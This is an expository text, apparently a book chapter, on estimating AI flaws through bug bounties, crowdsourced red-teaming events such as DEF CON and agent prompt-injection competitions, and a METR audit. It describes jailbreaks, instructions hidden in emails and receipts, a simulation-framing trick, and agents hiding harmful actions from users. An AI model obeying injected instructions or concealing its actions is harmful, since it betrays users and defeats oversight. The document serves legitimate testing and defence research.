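Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied programs called fuzzers, which feed other programs huge numbers of generated inputs to see which cause crashes. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same bugs in half the time. In one set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would have cut the time from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. Finding additional bugs in the same time required far more machines, since each doubling added only a roughly constant number of bugs.

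Their explanation uses the formula from the start of this section. Every input has the same probability p of finding a given bug, so n inputs find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the most common bug takes about 1,000 inputs to find, the next 2,000, the next 4,000 and so on. Each doubling of the inputs then reveals about one more bug. The result depends on there being a few common bugs and a long tail of rare ones, and it wouldn't hold if all bugs were equally hard to find.

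For most of these experiments, Böhme and Falk recorded single runs and rescaled the times to simulate hundreds of machines that shared every useful discovery instantly. This underestimates the computing power that real machines would need. When they ran 32 fuzzers side by side without sharing discoveries, the fuzzers did little better than simpler ones that didn't use their earlier results. That supports the idea that a crowd wastes effort when its members can't build on one another's work, although people don't share ideas as easily as machines share files.

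If human testers resembled fuzzers, enlarging the crowd would soon find too few new flaws to justify the insurer's extra cost. Suppose 200 testers find 40 flaws and each doubling adds 5. Then 400 testers would find 45 and 800 would find 50, so the insurer would pay four times as much for 10 more flaws.

People seem to do better than identical machines. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public bug bounties on the platform HackerOne. The number of bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs. They argue that each new person brings different skills and a different way of thinking, and so can find bugs that the others would miss. In the model, another machine has the same p as the rest, while another person may have a high p for a flaw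 that everyone else has almost no chance of finding.

The comparison isn't an experiment, however, and two other explanations could account for much of the result. Large, widely used products probably have more bugs and also attract more researchers. The data also consist of rewards, so they seem to leave out people who searched and found nothing. If so, every researcher in the data found at least one bug, and some of the growth comes from how researchers were counted. The study doesn't show that doubling the invitations to one event will double the number of flaws found.

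Its findings about time are easier to apply. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined roughly as time to the power −0.4, so the rate in week 16 would be about a third of the rate in week 1. Each researcher found a limited number of bugs in any one programme, though the article gives the limit as about 40 in its text and about 400 in a figure caption. Later bugs earned higher rewards, but the chance of finding them fell faster than the rewards rose, so a researcher's expected payoff from a tenth bug was about a third of that from the first. Researchers tended to move on, and each new programme launched in a month was associated with one or two fewer reports to each existing programme. This is a reason to expect a bounty to find few flaws like B, even if it stays open for years, because hardly anyone has an incentive to spend 40 unpaid hours preparing to look for one.

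Bounties can still be cheap. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 for 501 rewards, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox's cost about $570,000 for 190, or $3,000 each. Outsiders in these programmes found 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome patched and announced, and 24% of Firefox's. Network Computing, a trade publication, quotes the paper's comparison with in-house staff: rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team would cost around $500 a day.

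That calculation favours bounties partly because a company pays its own staff for days when they find nothing, but doesn't pay a bounty hunter who finds nothing. The daily figures also count only rewards, not the pay of the staff who check the reports. So the study supports the claim that bounties give a company good value for money, but not that bounty hunters are more productive per hour than employees. Most people who received a reward received only one, which is consistent with many testers each contributing a little. Around three-quarters of the patched vulnerabilities were found outside the bounty programmes, so neither company could have relied on its bounty alone.

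### Private audits and open contests for smart contracts

The closest parallel to the insurer's choice comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Developers can hire a firm to audit the code privately or open it to a contest where anyone can look for flaws and win a share of the prizes. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) says that private audits are limited by the perspectives of a few individuals, and that Code4rena, a contest platform, has completed more than 450 audits and found thousands of distinct vulnerabilities. The paper does not measure the difference it claims between the two methods.

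Code4rena's contests check which reported bugs are real, which is one thing a fair count needs. Experienced auditors chosen by the community review the reports and decide with the project's developers, according to *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025), which collected reports from 352 contests. Contests may still miss flaws. *FTSmartAudit* (2024) used language models to search contracts and found 13 flaws that were absent from the contest reports, but this evidence is provisional because the flaws had been submitted to Code4rena and not yet confirmed.

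*Defying the Odds* (2024), a study in which 35 participants reviewed contracts for the Solana blockchain, provides real values for the model. Only seven participants found any valid vulnerability, and nobody found them all. Four found one particular type, and two, or 5.7%, found another. If every reviewer had a 5.7% chance of finding the second type, a group of five would find it 25% of the time and a group of 40 would find it 90% of the time. But with only two successes to estimate from, the true chance could plausibly be between 1% and 19%, and a group of five would then succeed between 5% and 65% of the time. Short reviews are also weak evidence of what five people could do in several months.

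None of these works tests an audit firm and a contest on the same contract with the same budget, and published records can't easily fill the gap. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) compared the findings of several audit firms without access to the other firms' unpublished audits, and it had to translate their categories into its own. The other firms also counted many code-quality points that its own auditors would have left to an appendix, so the number of findings partly reflected each firm's reporting habits. Contest participants can also read the source code, so they are better informed than the insurer's weekend testers.

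### Where the comparison with software fails

Deciding what counts as one flaw is harder for an AI system than for ordinary software. A software bug usually has a location in the code, and two reports that lead to the same faulty line describe the same bug. A jailbreak has no such location, so if one tester asks Alder for a diagnosis as a worried parent and another asks as a worried nurse, a judge could reasonably record one flaw or two. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) faced this problem in measuring the cost of attacking models. Dividing the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found gives an average cost, but it counts a hundred minor variants of one trick as a hundred discoveries. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and finding a single trick with many variants is harder than finding one of a hundred unrelated tricks.

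If the judge treats every wording as a separate flaw, nearly all flaws appear once and the Good–Turing estimate approaches 100%. If the judge puts every jailbreak under one heading, the estimate approaches zero. The insurer should write the rule for grouping reports before seeing them, and calculate the estimate under a stricter and a looser rule to see how much it changes.

Judges also make mistakes about whether an attack succeeded at all. *AI Security Leaderboard* checked its automated judge against human reviewers and found that, for one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge missed 21 of the 85 cases the reviewers had marked as successful attacks. False alarms can distort the estimate more than misses, because each tends to be different and so adds to the number of flaws that appear only once.

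Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. If the right idea works only one time in five and testers try each idea only once, their rate of discovery falls to a fifth of what it was. The crowd's chance of finding flaw A then drops from 97% to 73%, and the auditors' chance of finding flaw B drops from 83% to 30%. Repeating each promising attempt would recover much of the loss, but testers would try fewer ideas.

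*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the Good–Turing idea to estimate, before an AI system is released, how often users will encounter kinds of failure that testers haven't yet seen. It points out that software testers typically try to cover a program's possible inputs and outputs evenly, while AI testers want to cover the ways people will use the system. The inputs tried by a crowd competing for prizes are a poor sample of those uses.

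*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) instead measures how much effort it takes to make AI agents fail. For each harmful request, it tries attack strategies in sequence and records which one succeeds first. A discovery curve plots the share of requests that have succeeded after each strategy, and the area under the curve summarises how early the failures appeared. Suppose that ten strategies together break each of two systems on 60% of requests. If the first strategy accounts for all the successes on one system, the area is 10 × 0.6 = 6. If each strategy adds 6 percentage points on the other, the area is 3.3. The overall success rates are identical, but an attacker would need far less effort to break the first system.

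The insurer could use a curve like this to judge whether longer sessions are worth paying for, but only if it knew how long people had worked. Public AI tests don't always record those hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a bounty for jailbreaks, had to estimate them from testers' activity and a survey, and cautions that people may have overstated their time. The insurer should log when each tester starts and stops, including those who find nothing, because it can't calculate a rate of discovery from the successful testers alone.

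## Running a short crowdsourced test

Two days of testing can take months to prepare. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers of a public red-teaming event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference had three months to plan it and still changed the prizes after the first day. The insurer will face most of the same decisions for its weekend with Alder. Records of the DEF CON event and several others give some idea of what can go wrong with each decision.

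### Choosing the target and the forbidden outcomes

The insurer has to decide whether participants will attack the language model alone or all of Alder, including the software around the model. The slow-database failure occurs only in the whole system, so testing the model alone would miss it.

The test copy also needs the same settings as the version members use. The target at DEF CON in 2024 was OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a model that screens out harmful requests and replies. While judging reports, McGregor and colleagues found that the link between the two models was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo could still comply. Many reports reflected this setting, and a fixed refusal might have stopped some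 of the jailbreaks.

Organisers sometimes remove a safeguard on purpose. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which people hid instructions in emails, files and web pages to make AI agents misbehave. Because the organisers were studying the models themselves, they asked vendors to turn off their extra filters, so the results don't show how well the vendors' complete products would have resisted.

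Testers also need access to every route an attacker could use. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made through the chat. If the insurer lets its testers type messages but not upload receipts, it may prevent them from testing the easier route.

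The next step is to choose the forbidden outcomes. A fixed list makes success easier to judge, but participants won't divide their attempts evenly across it. At DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight models, choosing among the 21 tasks. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,350 conversations were about the hidden credit card number, and only 414 (2.4%) were about harmful behaviour that appears in another language but not in English. The insurer could put "wrong figures in Vietnamese" on its list and find that hardly anyone had tried it.

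Success rates at that event varied widely between tasks. Judges accepted 76% of submissions claiming to show faulty maths and 61% of those claiming to show an invented place, but only 20% of those claiming that a model had excused human rights violations, according to ITPro Today. The most reliable method was to put a false premise in the question. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected its economy, and the model described the country's large ore reserves, although Qatar isn't a significant producer. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. The results suggest that the models of 2023 were more easily misled by users' mistaken assumptions than by familiar tricks, so users could cause errors without intending to.

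Accounts of the event differ on whether role-play worked. ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted well-known role-play prompts, such as a request to act as an evil twin. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play among the successful strategies. The two accounts may be describing different kinds of role-play.

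By 2024 the organisers wanted more than single bad answers. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 tries to catch a failure. One bad answer is therefore little evidence that the model fails more often than its developer claims. The organisers asked participants to show that OLMo departed from its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. A report had to explain why the flaw mattered, give evidence for it and identify the conflict with the card. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* adds that participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad output.

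Suppose Alder's card states that at least 99% of its figures are correct in every language it supports. One wrong figure in Vietnamese doesn't contradict this. But if a tester asks 20 new questions in Vietnamese and gets three wrong figures, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a system with a 1% error rate would make three or more errors in only about one in 1,000 such tests. The tester has to choose the new questions before she sees any answers. The calculation doesn't apply if she collects failures all afternoon and then reports the worst 20.

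This approach works only if the card makes claims that someone could disprove. The organisers deliberately put ambitious claims in OLMo's card for the event, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. One tester, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the panel changed the card to exclude that use. A developer can rule out uses as people find them unsafe, as happened here, or list the permitted uses and treat all others as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think the best solution probably combines the two. The insurer can list Alder's uses quite easily because there are only a few, but if its card doesn't mention languages, a tester who finds the Vietnamese error has no claim to report it against.

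### Recruiting testers

The number of registrations overstates how many people will contribute. In September 2025 HackerOne and Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran a ten-day event with 11 tasks that involved making AI systems misjudge a case or reveal protected data. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one task. At that rate, the insurer would need about 930 registrations to get 400 people who solve at least one task.

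The same event gives some idea of how well a crowd handles harder attacks. Of the 217 active participants, 213 (98%) solved the first task, while 74 (34%) solved the last, which took several steps to get past access controls and extract private performance reviews. The analysis counts people as active only if they solved at least one task, so the 98% leaves out anyone who tried the first task, failed and gave up. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last.

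The 34% is also hard to interpret because 47 active players never opened the last task. Of the 170 who did, 44% solved it. The other 96 had already beaten at least one task, so they may have lacked the skill for this one or run out of time. It's impossible to tell which from the logs, because Bozdemir and colleagues estimated effort from the number of times people launched a task. The safer conclusion for the insurer is that some members of a crowd can carry out an attack with several steps, but probably far fewer than can manage a simple jailbreak.

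A few people may also make most of the attempts. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had 464 participants, but the 50 most active made about 88% of its 271,588 attempts, an average of about 4,800 each, compared with 80 for each of the other 414. The top 50 had a similar share of the successes, which the researchers take as a sign that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. But if the same 50 people led on both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, so their influence may have come mainly from making more attempts rather than from skill. In either case, the crowd was less varied than one would expect from 464 participants.

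Testers' backgrounds affect what they look for. Most submissions at DEF CON in 2024 were attempts to get past OLMo's safeguards, as one would expect at a hacker conference. McGregor and colleagues admit that their panel could judge all the submissions partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds.

Singapore instead recruited people for their knowledge of languages and cultures. In November and December 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran an exercise in which over 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes, in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The exercise opened with an in-person event for specialists in culture, languages and AI, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new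 AI governance initiatives* reports more than 50 participants, which seems to count only this event, and names the models as Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION. Japan's six participants came from two universities, a research centre for language models, the country's AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

Before testing began, the organisers and testers listed the three main bias concerns in each country, up to 27 in all (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*). A single team in one country would have struggled to write that list. But the method mainly finds what participants already suspect, so it could still miss a stereotype that none of them had thought to mention.

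A second exercise, in 2026, was closer to the insurer's situation. Over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested applications for data leaks, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that they found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. Darshini Ramiah of IMDA told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that safeguards which seem robust in English can fail quietly in another language, script or regional slang. The insurer therefore needs Vietnamese speakers to attack Alder in Vietnamese as well as check its sums.

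Organisers can also choose testers by their past results. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an event whose testers came from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier national pilot. Selecting testers this way reduces the number who register and do nothing, but it favours people who are good at the earlier tasks. The insurer might reserve some places for members and for speakers of each language Alder supports, then fill the rest by open registration.

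### Protecting testers legally

Attacking a computer system without permission can be a crime. In the United States the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and it's unclear how far it applies to someone who uses prompts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. McGregor and colleagues want policies that give independent AI testers a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action if they test in good faith, even where a company has no reporting programme.

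For an organised event, the insurer can give written permission before anyone starts. The document should name the systems people may attack, the methods they may use, the dates, and what they must do if they find real data. If the permission covers only Alder's chat window, a tester who follows a leaked record into the claims database to confirm a serious flaw may be breaking the law. Permission to test everything the insurer owns could lead to 400 strangers reading medical records.

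The insurer can avoid much of this problem by testing a separate copy of Alder filled with invented member records. In the 2025 competition, one agent played a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and attackers tried to make it reveal another patient's data. The organisers had simulated the records and tools, so successful attacks exposed no real patients. However, a simulation may leave out conditions that matter. Unless the engineers also reproduce the slow claims database, testers won't see Alder treat a missing reply as confirmation.

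The insurer can give permission only for what it controls. If Alder runs on another company's model, that company's terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so the insurer also needs the company's permission. Otherwise the company might detect 400 people attacking at once and cut off the insurer's account on Saturday morning. Permission also doesn't make it legal to produce material that is illegal to possess, and the rules should prohibit testers from trying.

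### Setting the prizes

Participants tend to produce more of whatever the prizes reward. At DEF CON in 2023, the three people with the most points each won a graphics processor worth $4,500. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, which takes speed and a good choice of tasks and leaves little time to study any one failure. The 2025 agent competition divided $171,800 among people who had the most successes, the fastest successes or the first success against a given target. Dziemian and colleagues report a $40,000 prize fund.

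The first of those two competitions paid about $2.80 in prizes per success, and the second paid about $4.60. The cost per flaw was higher, because many of the successes used the same idea and these figures exclude staff and computing.

The DEF CON organisers found in 2024 that testers respond quickly to prizes. After half a day of judging, they raised the bounty for a documented flaw tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that made OLMo violate its model card. They judged all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, as AI Village reported at the time. Because people could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, from the second day the organisers paid for a jailbreak only if the tester showed a more general failure.

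One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the panel first rejected his single prompts, and again when it excluded jailbreaks from the small bounty. He kept going and won $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The remaining $350 would be seven small bounties. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without those early payments. They recommend designing rewards around systematic flaws while still recognising single examples, up to a limit.

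The insurer could pay $50 for a tester's first three single examples and $500 for a pattern with evidence. It should also set aside money for flaws outside Alder's three rules, or the woman who finds the Vietnamese error will again get nothing. A small pilot round would help expose loopholes before the prizes are at stake. Dziemian and colleagues opened their competition with a pilot of four scenarios, which they left out of the reported results.

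### Hiding the models' names

Whether testers know the models' names matters mostly when an event compares several models or several versions of one. Testers who know which is which may concentrate on the most famous model or on the one they already know how to break.

Gray Swan, which ran the 2025 agent competition, kept the 22 models anonymous (Gray Swan, 2025). Giving each model a fixed false name isn't quite enough, because people tend to start at the top of a list. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different random set of names, listed them alphabetically and selected the first by default, so the default model varied randomly between participants. Most models then had between 130 and 160 attackers. The number of attempts still varied considerably, with about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, of which 0.5% succeeded, and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, of which 8.5% succeeded.

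Keeping the models anonymous doesn't correct for one joining late. OpenAI's o3 entered the agent competition after testers had practiced on other models for weeks, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it. If the insurer wants to compare two versions of Alder, both should be available from the start of the test.

The organisers need to keep their own record of the names they hide from testers. The data from DEF CON in 2023 didn't identify the vendors. Some had supplied research models with little safety training, and others had supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. Analysts could describe how the models failed as a group, but had little basis for saying which model or system was safer. Hiding names also makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker knows that she is talking to Alder and may have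 read about the model behind it.

### Judging submissions and hearing appeals

At DEF CON in 2024, 495 people produced 200 reports, and the panel had to treat each one as a short scientific argument. It checked the simplest requirements first and sent most reports back at that stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common reason was that the tester gave only one example of a known failure, with no evidence of a pattern.

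McGregor and colleagues do not give the number of accepted reports, but the payments imply an upper limit. The organisers paid out $7,400, including the engineer's $1,000 bonus and at least $1,000 for 20 or more small bounties. That left at most $5,400, enough for ten $500 bounties. If every payment followed the revised rates, at most ten of the 200 reports, or 5%, met the full standard.

A program can judge some outcomes faster and more consistently than a panel. In the HackerOne and Hack The Box event, players proved success by submitting a hidden code. Some solved the last task without using the feature that the intended attack relied on, and the organisers accepted this because they were grading the outcome. A judge who looked for the intended route would have rejected real failures of the AI system.

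Dziemian and colleagues used two judges for most of their scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's reply hid this from the user. An attack usually had to pass both to count as successful. That rule suited a study of concealed attacks, but it would be wrong for Alder, where a false claim should count as a successful attack even if Alder tells the member about it.

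Other outcomes need judges with particular knowledge. The 2024 panel consulted legal experts and found that some output was illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. Singapore's organisers wrote a guide to what counted as harmful, and IMDA recommends consulting people in each country so that the threshold for harm matches local expectations. The organisers could use software to group the English results by topic, but they analysed those in regional languages by hand, with the participants' help. The insurer should budget for this work before it invites Vietnamese speakers, or nobody will be able to judge their reports.

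In the 2025 agent competition, AI systems judged submissions first, and experts from the UK's AI Security Institute could review those judgements on appeal. Appeals can correct the rejection of a valid attack but not the acceptance of an invalid one, because testers have no reason to appeal a decision in their favour. Appeals alone therefore push up the number of recorded successes. To balance this, the insurer could also have a person check a random sample of the accepted submissions.

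When a dispute is about evidence, talking to testers may work better than a formal appeal. At DEF CON in 2024, volunteers helped participants improve their reports and took their side in discussions with the panel. Dustin Farley, who took part, recalls asking the panel what a model card was and whether he needed statistics. He then added nine more examples, the percentage of wrong answers and the part of the card he was disputing, and resubmitted his report. Such coaching produces better evidence, although it favours people who are in the room and willing to ask.

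The panel could also check reports against a log of every prompt and reply, which made it harder for testers to present only the failures. In several cases, spot checks showed that a tester's argument didn't match the tester's own data.

A log also allows the organisers to say what they counted, which differs a lot between events.

| Event | People | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
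|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | 15% |
| Agent competition, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, 2025 | 217 active | 2,116 task launches | 1,772 | 84% |
| Hidden-instruction competition, published 2026 | 464 | 271,588 chats | 8,648 | 3.2% |

In the event with the 84% figure, a player could send many messages after launching a task, and the whole session counted as one attempt, so the figure doesn't mean that the event's targets were the weakest. The agent competition's 3.4% becomes 12.7% when counted per user session, the unit its researchers chose.

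The organisers' slides for DEF CON in 2023 show 2,702 submissions accepted out of 6,384, but ITPro Today describes 2,702 as the number of submissions. The acceptance rate is 42%, although the slides give 45.39% without explanation. In the hidden-instruction competition, participants submitted 67,634 of their chats for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Nobody judged the rest, so they count as failures even if the agent misbehaved.

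### Removing duplicates

In the hidden-instruction competition, the ratio of successes to attempts stayed roughly constant from beginning to end for every model, so total successes grew almost in a straight line. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. This steady growth doesn't show that the crowd kept finding new flaws at the same rate.

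Suppose Alder has a single flaw, and one trick exploits it 3% of the time. Using the trick 1,000 times will give about 30 successes, and using it 2,000 times will give about 60. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability q, n attempts give about q × n successes, so successes grow in proportion to attempts however many flaws there are. The number of distinct flaws found levels off, because more and more of the successes are repeats.

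The competition produced many more successful attacks than distinct outcomes. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of 19,600 attempts, or almost 1,700 times, and broke all 37 scenarios in the reported results. More than 1,600 of those successes must therefore have repeated an outcome that someone had already achieved on that model, though some may have used a new method. On Claude Opus 4.5, about 60 successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios.

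The trend is probably due in part to participants reusing attacks that worked. For several models, the number of successes rose faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which may be when people discovered an effective strategy and began applying it widely. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

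The organisers had removed only exact duplicates. They computed a short fingerprint of each attack's text and deleted repeats of the same text against the same model in the same scenario. Changing one comma gives a different fingerprint, so the 8,648 successes are different texts rather than different flaws.

A looser method is to group attacks with similar wording. In both agent competitions, researchers turned each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then linked pairs whose similarity exceeded 0.8 in one study and 0.9 in the other, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Attacks connected by a chain of links formed one group. This method can put two quite different attacks together if a series of intermediate versions connects them. It can also separate two attacks that exploit the same weakness in different words.

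For repairs, the insurer would do better to group reports by cause, although this takes an engineer's time. Suppose one tester hides an instruction in a receipt and another hides one in a doctor's letter. If Alder follows both because it treats uploaded text as commands, the engineer has one flaw to fix. She should mark the duplicates but keep them in the file, because the Good–Turing estimate requires them.

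### Passing the findings on

The insurer has to decide who gets the findings, how soon and in how much detail. Publishing an attack helps other companies protect their products, but it also shows attackers flaws that nobody has fixed yet. McGregor and colleagues say there is still no agreement on what to disclose about AI flaws, or when.

Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models whose weights are public, and gave the British and American government institutes the full set. The public got the test scenarios without the attacks, plus 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed ones. This limits misuse, though a small company with a product like Alder would have to ask for the full test. The researchers behind the 2025 agent competition kept their attacks private, partly so that developers couldn't prepare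 their models for those particular attacks. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event released the conversations from it as a partly public dataset for research.

A developer can also respond by changing what it claims about the model. During the 2024 event, the panel amended OLMo's card to say that people shouldn't use it for legal advice. The warning helps careful users who read the card, but OLMo could still give the same advice to everyone else. The developers received the jailbreak reports and planned to use them for the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

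Alder should fix the Vietnamese error rather than only note in its documentation that figures may be wrong in that language. The insurer should also warn affected members at once, since they can run into the error in ordinary use and a warning gives an attacker nothing useful. It should privately report the hidden instruction in the receipt to the model's supplier, because other products that read uploaded documents may have the same weakness. If it also tells the testers when they may publish, the supplier has a reason to fix the flaw before then.

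## Running a sustained third-party audit

An audit takes as much preparation as a public event, but more of it is negotiation. The insurer could set the rules for its red-teaming weekend by itself. Auditors, however, need it to give them access to its records and let its engineers talk freely, and in return it will want a say in what they publish.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Anthropic had to settle such terms before METR could assess how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR's staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI developers now use their own models to help build the next ones. METR argues in the report's opening that if this greatly speeds up the work, extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly (unofficial German translation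 in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

### Agreeing the scope and the right to publish

The auditors and the insurer should first write down which questions the audit will try to answer. Five people can find out in six months whether Alder ever files a claim that the member hasn't confirmed, but "Is Alder safe?" is too broad to answer in that time. The agreement should also name the versions, records and staff the auditors will have access to. If they find a flaw that is already harming members, they should have to report it the same day.

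METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the pace from rising further. Anthropic's concerns limited the scope to some extent. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and the company withheld relevant information in a few cases, according to extracts from METR's report in thezvi's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

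Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed information. Otherwise, readers couldn't have told a complete report from a heavily cut one.

A developer's right to remove material from a report can be fairly harmless. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. He thought it reasonable for the company to review a public report of this kind, which METR hadn't intended as formal oversight. In November 2026, however, METR couldn't give the same assurance about conclusions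 and tone.

Alder's auditors could ask for a narrower clause, for example one that lets the insurer remove only members' data and details that would help an attacker. The insurer would have to give a written reason for each removal, and a named outsider would settle disputes within ten days. If the insurer refuses, the auditors should decide before they start whether a report on its terms is worth writing.

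### Learning how the system works

The auditors should ask for Alder's original records, because a summary leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant at the time. They also need a test copy of Alder in which they can change the conditions.

The records METR received included benchmark scores and sample tasks for unreleased models, histories of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of code written, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR's staff also conducted about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers, whom they considered the best-informed people at the company on how to measure the acceleration.

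Interviews can reveal what the files leave out, such as why a manager closed a report, but interviewing employees at random is a poor way to search a large organisation. Suppose 40 of the insurer's 2,000 employees, or 2%, know that Alder files claims when the database is slow. If the auditors picked 15 employees at random, they would have only a 26% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵) of interviewing at least one of the 40. With more time, the auditors can find the March report in the files, talk to the engineer who wrote it and ask her who closed it.

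A longer audit also gives auditors time to correct their mistakes. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it still wasn't confident at the end. A two-week deadline might have led it to publish a view it later gave up.

### Forming and testing hypotheses

Suppose Alder's auditors find 90 complaints about claims that members say they never confirmed. If the members have forgotten, the logs will contain their confirmations. If Alder is misreading replies such as "maybe later", the claims will follow unclear replies and occur on any day. If the software is treating silence as consent, the logs will contain no reply, and the claims will cluster on days when something delayed the exchange.

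The logs show that 81 of the 90 claims went through without a reply, on six days when the claims database was slow. That is strong evidence that the slow database was the cause, but something else might have happened on those days. To test this, the auditors enter 100 test claims without confirming any, and slow the database for 50 chosen at random. Alder files all 50 of the delayed claims and none of the others. Now that the auditors know the cause, they can work out the worst consequence, for instance by keeping the test database slow for a whole day.

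METR couldn't run an experiment like this, because nobody can repeat a year of Anthropic's research without AI. Instead, it used the records to compare explanations. METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute wasn't the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess, as Infobae reports, was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain. It also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. METR therefore had stronger evidence that the pace had changed than it had for why it changed.

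Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. METR would have given the public a much higher number if it had relied on these polls, but it considered them very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in its *Featured Research*, the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR gives reasons to doubt even that.

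### What METR concluded

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores from the research group Epoch. Since October 2025, AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

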